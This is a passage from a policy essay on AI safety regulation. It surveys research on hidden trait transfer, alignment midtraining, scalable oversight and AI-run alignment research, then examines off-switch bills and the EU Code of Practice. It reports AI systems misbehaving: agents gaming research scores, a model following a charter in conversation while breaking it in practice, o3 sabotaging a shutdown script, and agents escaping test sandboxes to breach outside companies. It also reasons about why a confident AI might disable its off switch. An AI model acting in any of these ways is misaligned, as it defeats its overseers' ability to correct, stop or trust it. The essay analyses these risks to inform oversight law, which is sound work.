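Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then showed that the effect does not require LoRA or a shared starting point, at least in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the two models had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points among them. Much of the hidden signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained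 in the Pythia models.

A trait can also last through several rounds of copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three teacher models to prefer owls and passed the preference down ten generations through numbers alone. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated model never did so in 300 attempts. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction, which an inspector who read only the answers would have missed.

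These results give Christiano's position some support, because companies increasingly train models on the output of older ones, and a trait that nobody chose to keep could persist. The support is limited because every generation in the owl experiment was a fresh copy of the same model, so none was more capable than the last. A superintelligence would probably come from a new training run, perhaps with a new architecture, and transfer between different models is weak. The results also make a rule that only requires testing a model's answers look inadequate. A requirement to record which models produced the training data would take little effort to meet and would help an inspector decide where to look.

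### Early training and later training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which uses most of the computing power, and then post-train it to be an assistant. If pretraining has lasting effects, a design requirement could apply to the training data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work by Ji and colleagues in which further training quickly erased behaviour learned in post-training, while behaviour from pretraining was much more robust.

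*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in dangerous situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

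The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the one also trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Because those documents covered scenarios similar to the test questions, the researchers also used questions for which they had written no documents, and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI from the training text helped less, reducing the rates to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second. So adding stories about good machines would be more useful than filtering out stories about evil ones.

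The difference remained after post-training. With a system prompt for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained on good examples. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so developers may not need to start early. This is evidence against the view that safety has to be there from the beginning. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with clearer examples of bad behaviour may be easier to correct.

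Answering a multiple-choice question well is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and models of this size cannot manage such tasks. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning, so they could not say whether the effect would last through that training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used larger models, of up to 110 billion parameters, and got less encouraging results. They invented a job in which the model sends out trading ships, and trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of the job in which the charter and maximum profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment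 with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher put profit ahead of the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A regulator who interviewed it would have learned very little about how it would dispatch ships. Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples with reinforcement learning in a different model. In the version that did not reason before answering, the charter documents made the model follow the charter only 8 percentage points more often.

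The two studies are compatible. Early training lasts when later training does not contradict it, but a small amount of contrary data can overturn it. The results from Tice and colleagues give Christiano's position some support, but a commercial developer will put a model through much more training, some of which will reward getting results over following rules. The charter experiment also resembles, on a small scale, what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, since a system professed one motive and acted on another. However, it did not involve a jump in capability, and the researchers could see and measure the failure. Baines and colleagues add that companies' own methods, which are largely secret, may work better. If a law required safe training data, an inspector would also have to test the finished model, checking both what it says and what it does.

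### Weak overseers and strong models

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker system, or a person, can reliably supervise a stronger one. Leike's plan depends on it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how it fails as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise and a "Houdini" tries to evade supervision, and rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

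p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They then estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability.

They also modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer is 500 points behind in general ability and 300 points behind at the game, and that skill rises at the same rate for both roles. In a single step, the overseer succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, the gap at the game falls to 50 points per step and each step succeeds 43% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, this falls to 16% because three checks have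 to succeed.

For each game, the researchers estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
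| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate had a much higher success rate than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap grew. Engels and colleagues also calculated how long control would last if developers had to repeat the process and a single failure meant losing control permanently. Control would have an even chance of lasting 69 rounds at a success rate of 99%, but only about one round at the rate for debate.

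These numbers support Yudkowsky and Soares's warning more than Leike's plan, but they do not show that oversight is hopeless. In three of the four games, Guards gained more from extra ability than Houdinis did, as a chain of supervision requires. The exception was hiding faults in code, and even there the stronger models were mainly better at writing faults that worked and no better at concealing them.

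However, the models were role-playing, because the researchers had told them to evade supervision. The Guards also had fewer tools than a company, which can search its logs, restrict a model's access or shut it down. Most importantly, the figures are extrapolations from models available by early 2025. They are a useful argument for keeping the capability gap between overseer and overseen small, but 9.4% is not a reliable estimate of the probability of controlling a superintelligence.

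### AI systems as safety researchers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one and found that the strong model outperformed the weaker one. They called this weak-to-strong generalization and hoped it might also hold when people supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers have since improved on this work. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), for instance, describes a training method that lets a strong model learn quickly from a weaker one and keep improving after surpassing it.

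Anthropic handed the problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a student recovers:

(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and correct answers would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has closed 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On math problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was usually right, so they could do well without solving the problem the researchers had set.

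In August 2026, a second Anthropic team moved from this puzzle to faults that users encounter in real products. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such faults for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. They then saw their score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that noticeably damaged the small model's general abilities.

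The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same tests. On the seven faults the humans chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

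A smaller experiment bears more directly on Leike's plan. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of around 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker AI system can help align a stronger one. However, the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. The early version had also received some alignment training already, and the alignment score covered only the ten faults.

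Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. That is reassuring, but these agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself. Leike's plan would also become riskier if models' reasoning became harder to monitor.

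The agents succeeded on faults that people had already identified and learned to measure, which the paper's title calls "well-characterized". Anthropic's blog post about the study has a bolder title without that qualifier, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research for which no such test exists, and that category includes faults that might first appear in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap given the effect that 164 examples had on the charter.

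If Leike is right, the systems that need to be trustworthy are the ones that do research inside AI companies. A company may use such a system for months before selling it, or never sell it. A legal design requirement that took effect only when a product reached the market would therefore miss models while they were helping to build their successors.

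## A required off switch: California's SB 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act

An off switch is one of the oldest proposals for controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have legally required companies to have an off switch, as would the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which has been before Congress since July 2026. Neither bill requires that the AI system let anyone use the switch, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it would.

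### Why a machine might disable its switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision by a robot about an action that may be good or bad for a human. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

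Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, which gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch when the human makes no mistakes, and that it loses by doing so when it is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad.

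Most designs in AI research lack this uncertainty. The machine takes the objective it is given as correct, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, as in step 2, rather than as evidence of what people want.

Uncertainty is not enough if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is now 90% sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, whereas waiting is worth

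0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 5.7

The robot now does better by ignoring her, and by its own estimate this benefits her. Ignoring a person is sometimes the right decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

How many mistakes the robot will tolerate depends on how confident it is. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the limits are:

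| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the top row, a robot with a less reliable supervisor than this would switch itself off. In the other two it would go ahead without her. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option:

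Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about the action's value makes waiting more attractive for the robot if her decisions respond to that value at all. Waiting is less attractive when the robot's estimate of the value is strongly positive or strongly negative.

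This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence would accept correction, because it would probably know a lot about what people want and have good reason to think that people make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey them. This does little harm if the machine has learned correctly, but people need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong, and such a machine behaves in the same way.

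Designers can't simply add more doubt, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them. Doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more steeply when it has more actions to choose from, so deference would reduce usefulness most in the most capable systems. Developers in a race would therefore be tempted to build systems that are too confident, as predicted in step 4 of the argument from superintelligence.

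The game leaves out a lot, including any source of information for the robot other than the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may know things that the human doesn't, and it then sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. This is closer to the case of a superintelligence, which would know much that its operators didn't.

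Today's language models are not built to calculate in this way, but some have resisted shutdown in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 to allow a shutdown, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this behaviour even if the model has no wish to survive. The model could also edit the script, whereas a company can keep its real switch where the model has no access. Legislators can require that kind of switch even if the problem in the game remains unsolved.

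### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds from 2027. The legislature's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not superintelligence, so a legislator who doubted that superintelligence was coming could still support the bill.

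Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and all of the model's derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that had been fine-tuned or combined with other software. The developer also had to write down when it would use the switch and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Since these duties began before training, they would have applied even to models that a company used only for its own research.

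When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download and run a copy that the company cannot switch off. SB 1047, as passed by the legislature, did not require the off switch to reach these copies, because it covered only models "controlled by a developer." The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in 2024 that the kill switch would devastate open-source development because programmers would fear losing the models they had built on, but the passed text does not support this fear. The same limit would have made the switch useless against a dangerous model that was already on thousands of computers.

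SB 1047 required a second switch, in the data centre. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. The bill defined a cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. This switch had the advantage of being controlled by a different company from the model's developer. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a stolen copy on a few rented machines would not have triggered the requirement.

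Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power. These fines applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely failed to build an off switch risked a court order rather than a fine of this size.

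Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that covering only large and expensive models might give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialized models could be equally dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

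Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, and neither of his objections works well against it. The first, that small models can also be dangerous, is a reason to cover more models. The second is stronger against audits and risk assessments than against the shutdown duty, because a company needs one shutdown mechanism for its model whether customers use it to write poetry or to run a power station. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

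Newsom made a better point in his veto message when he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A later California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that legislatures acting early may require something useless, while those waiting for stronger evidence may find that a sudden jump in capability has made the risk impossible to reduce. Replying to the veto, Senator Wiener's office emphasized that companies' voluntary commitments are not enforceable. California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025, but it does not include the shutdown duty.

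### The breaches of 2026

In 2024 few people could cite a case of an AI agent attacking outsiders without permission, but by the end of July 2026 there were several. The best-documented case began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's account that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database.

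METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Neither motive is a wish to survive or take power, and these agents were well short of superintelligence.

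Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is partly right to describe the breach as a system doing what its operators directed it to do. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the evaluation prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation". But OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the models took an instruction much further than their operator intended.

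The timing is the most instructive part for a law about off switches. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents at any time, but for a week after the attack it did not know it had a reason to. Wiener compared this kind of weakness to ataxia.

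On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI then reported that an agent in a training run had got past its internet restrictions on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. In the incidents that the two companies described in detail, the agents were in testing or training and were not serving customers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any model prevented its developer from switching it off.

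The American government had already used export controls as a makeshift kill switch in June. The Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government could therefore already make a company withdraw a model, but only by using a law meant for another purpose, and the resulting shutdown went far beyond what officials had asked for.

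### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), though some critics took the bill for a hasty reaction to the news. The sponsors later added the breach to their case for the bill.

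The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions every year.

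Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a model released in March until the following January at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in the year before its release. Officials could avoid this by counting all of a company's large models together, but a start-up that had built a very capable model and not yet sold anything would still be exempt. A superintelligence could plausibly come from such a start-up.

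A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the system), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the Act does not define a shutdown or mention stopping training. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling (slowing the system down), reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling among the abilities that developers must maintain, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it.

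Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow the government to step in:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

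The Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself and, as Anadolu explains, there would be no button in a government building. The company would also preserve the weights and records, notify users, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. It would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, which seems more sensible because such an incident can be over in three days.

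A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum emergency fine would quickly ruin it, though the largest developers could afford to hold out for longer.

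The most serious flaw is that none of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without some exclusion, companies would have to report every test in which a model misbehaved, and might run fewer tests. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test, as did the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the Act would cover such an incident. It also interprets the Act as applying only to systems offered to outsiders, which would exclude the unreleased model.

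A regulator could argue the opposite, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test that has broken into another company's servers has left that environment. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing," and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would go to court over the term's meaning. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

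The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. After that, supporters would have to reintroduce the bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced a separate kill switch bill in September with no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A blog post, *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked an attempt to pass Kennedy's bill quickly.

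Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, overriding a veto would require the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

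### Objections and replies

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out Thierer's case against the Act. He expects a legal requirement to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government asks instead of competing to be safer. This can happen when a rule sets a minimum for something that companies would otherwise keep improving. The argument is less convincing for off switches, because there is little sign that AI companies compete over how quickly they can shut down their models. A better worry is that officials and customers might become complacent and treat a certified switch as proof that a model is under control. A switch is little help to an operator who does not know what its agents are doing, as the week after the Hugging Face attack showed, and the Act does not require monitoring that would tell the operator.

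Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's supporters, disputes the claim that regulation slows innovation. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the sponsors' press release, arguing that developers who can stop their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets. But if that were reliably true, developers would build good switches without a law. Lieu's more modest argument is stronger. He argues that no law currently requires a company to be able to shut down its own system. A company that already has a switch would lose little by having to keep it working.

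Thierer also fears that officials would abuse the power and threaten free speech, since these systems produce and distribute information. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly for this reason. The sponsors can point to the requirement of proportionate action, the report to Congress after every order, and the right to go to court. But the definition of an incident is broad. Nearly every model sometimes pursues a goal its developer did not intend, such as flattering the user, and an official with a grudge could use that as a pretext for a shutdown. The company could then be offline for weeks before a judge ruled. A narrower list of incidents, or an order that expired unless a court renewed it, would answer much of this objection without weakening the switch.

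His point that American law does not govern Chinese systems is correct, and the sponsors have no real answer to it. The Act also could not switch off copies of a model that a developer has published. A company that only offered weights for download might fall outside the bill, which covers those who provide a hosted service or something like it. If the Secretary extended the duty to downloaded copies, no developer could comply, and the design requirement would become a ban on publishing large models. In an interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) republished in August, Lieu argued that action is urgent because closed-weight models, which companies keep on their own servers, are already carrying out unauthorized hacks. A switch can shut down such models, so the bill fits those incidents, apart from its exclusion for testing.

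### An off switch against a superintelligence

An off switch stops a dangerous system only if its operators notice the danger, decide to act, and can reach every copy. With today's agents, the difficulty has been noticing the danger. A superintelligence could prevent all three. It could behave well until it had copies elsewhere, as MIRI expects, or it could make itself so useful to hospitals, banks and power grids that nobody dared to turn it off. Both bills direct officials or developers to consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, but it also makes a system harder to switch off as people come to depend on it.

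The Act's remedy is also partly circular. If a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, the Secretary can order its developer to shut it down. This makes sense if the developer has another way to do it, such as cutting the power, but the Act does not require one. SB 1047 came closer to requiring one with its switch at the data centre, which does not rely on the model or the developer's software. Even that switch would fail if the system had persuaded the people in charge of it not to use it, or had already moved elsewhere.

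Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supports the Act but thinks the risk of extinction requires more. He is probably right on both counts. An off switch is most useful against systems below superintelligence, including those that do research inside AI companies and may help build superintelligence. Operators who could stop those systems during training, or when their conduct first looked suspicious, would have a chance to investigate before any successor existed. SB 1047 was better suited to this than the Kill Switch Act because it covered training and internal models, although its findings never mention superintelligence. Congress could extend the Kill Switch Act to cover training and internal models, and require companies to monitor internal agents and hold regular unannounced drills in which they have to find and stop one.

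## The European Union's Code of Practice: duties for models that might escape control

Neither of the American off-switch bills has become law. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models since August 2025 to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. The Act covers the subject in a few lines, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

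### From a recital to a legal duty

The AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely through the products that depend on the models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm, for example to public safety. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the text, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and in principle a model could drop out of the category because competitors had overtaken it, without having become any safer.

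Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The smallest computing cluster that SB 1047 covered could perform that many in about 28 hours. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

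The European Commission's *Recital 110* is the passage closest to the argument from superintelligence. It lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit in November 2023. The risk of models copying themselves or training others comes from a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier.

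In 2019 the Commission's expert group moved superintelligence into a footnote because its members disagreed about it. Recital 110 avoids that disagreement by leaving the word out, so a legislator who rejected step 1 of the argument could still accept the recital, as with SB 1047.

The duties themselves are in Article 55, since a recital explains a law but imposes no duties. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes it. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties all govern the developer's conduct, and none requires the model itself to have a particular property.

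Article 14 of the AI Act does require that people be able to deactivate high-risk systems safely, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out. But a system counts as high-risk mainly because of what it is used for, such as ranking job applicants, so the requirement does not cover the most powerful models as such.

### How the Code treats loss of control

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other researchers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, was among the chairs. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has developers start by identifying the risks their models pose. For most risks, from major accidents to threats to democracy, the developer decides which are relevant.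 But every signatory must assess four risks regardless: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

The Code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It mentions possible causes such as deception, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems. The developer has to write scenarios of how this could happen with its own model. The developer then looks for sources of the risk, including capabilities such as evading human oversight, replicating, and automating AI research.

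The Code also lists ten "propensities", or tendencies, that count as possible sources:

- misalignment with what people intend, or with human values
- using capabilities in harmful ways, for example to deceive
- making things up, bias, and unreliable performance
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for duties that the law would impose on a person in the same position
- pursuing goals, harmfully resisting changes to them, or seeking power
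- colluding with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

The fifth entry is step 2 of the argument from superintelligence. The Code treats resistance as something to look for in a particular model, so it neither endorses nor rejects MIRI's reasoning for that step. This makes the duty easier to defend than the theory behind it, because a developer who thinks MIRI is wrong should expect the search to find nothing.

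The Code requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to minimize the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable amount of time for evaluating most risks. Independent evaluators must usually take part. These rules make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only while it is being tested, though they cannot rule this out.

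### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The developer then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. The developer also adds a safety margin to account for weak tests, later improvements, and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose, for example, that a developer measures how often a model without safeguards manages to copy itself to another server in a simulation. The next tier starts at a success rate of T. If the measured rate is m and the margin is s, a simple rule is that the model stays below the tier when

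m + s < T

If the threshold T is 50%, m is 35% and the margin s is 10 points, then m + s is 45% and the model stays in the lower tier. If s is 20 points, the total is 55% and the developer must apply the stricter safeguards it planned for the higher tier. The Code sets no figure for the threshold or the margin, so two companies with identical models could reach opposite conclusions and both comply, as long as each could justify its choice.

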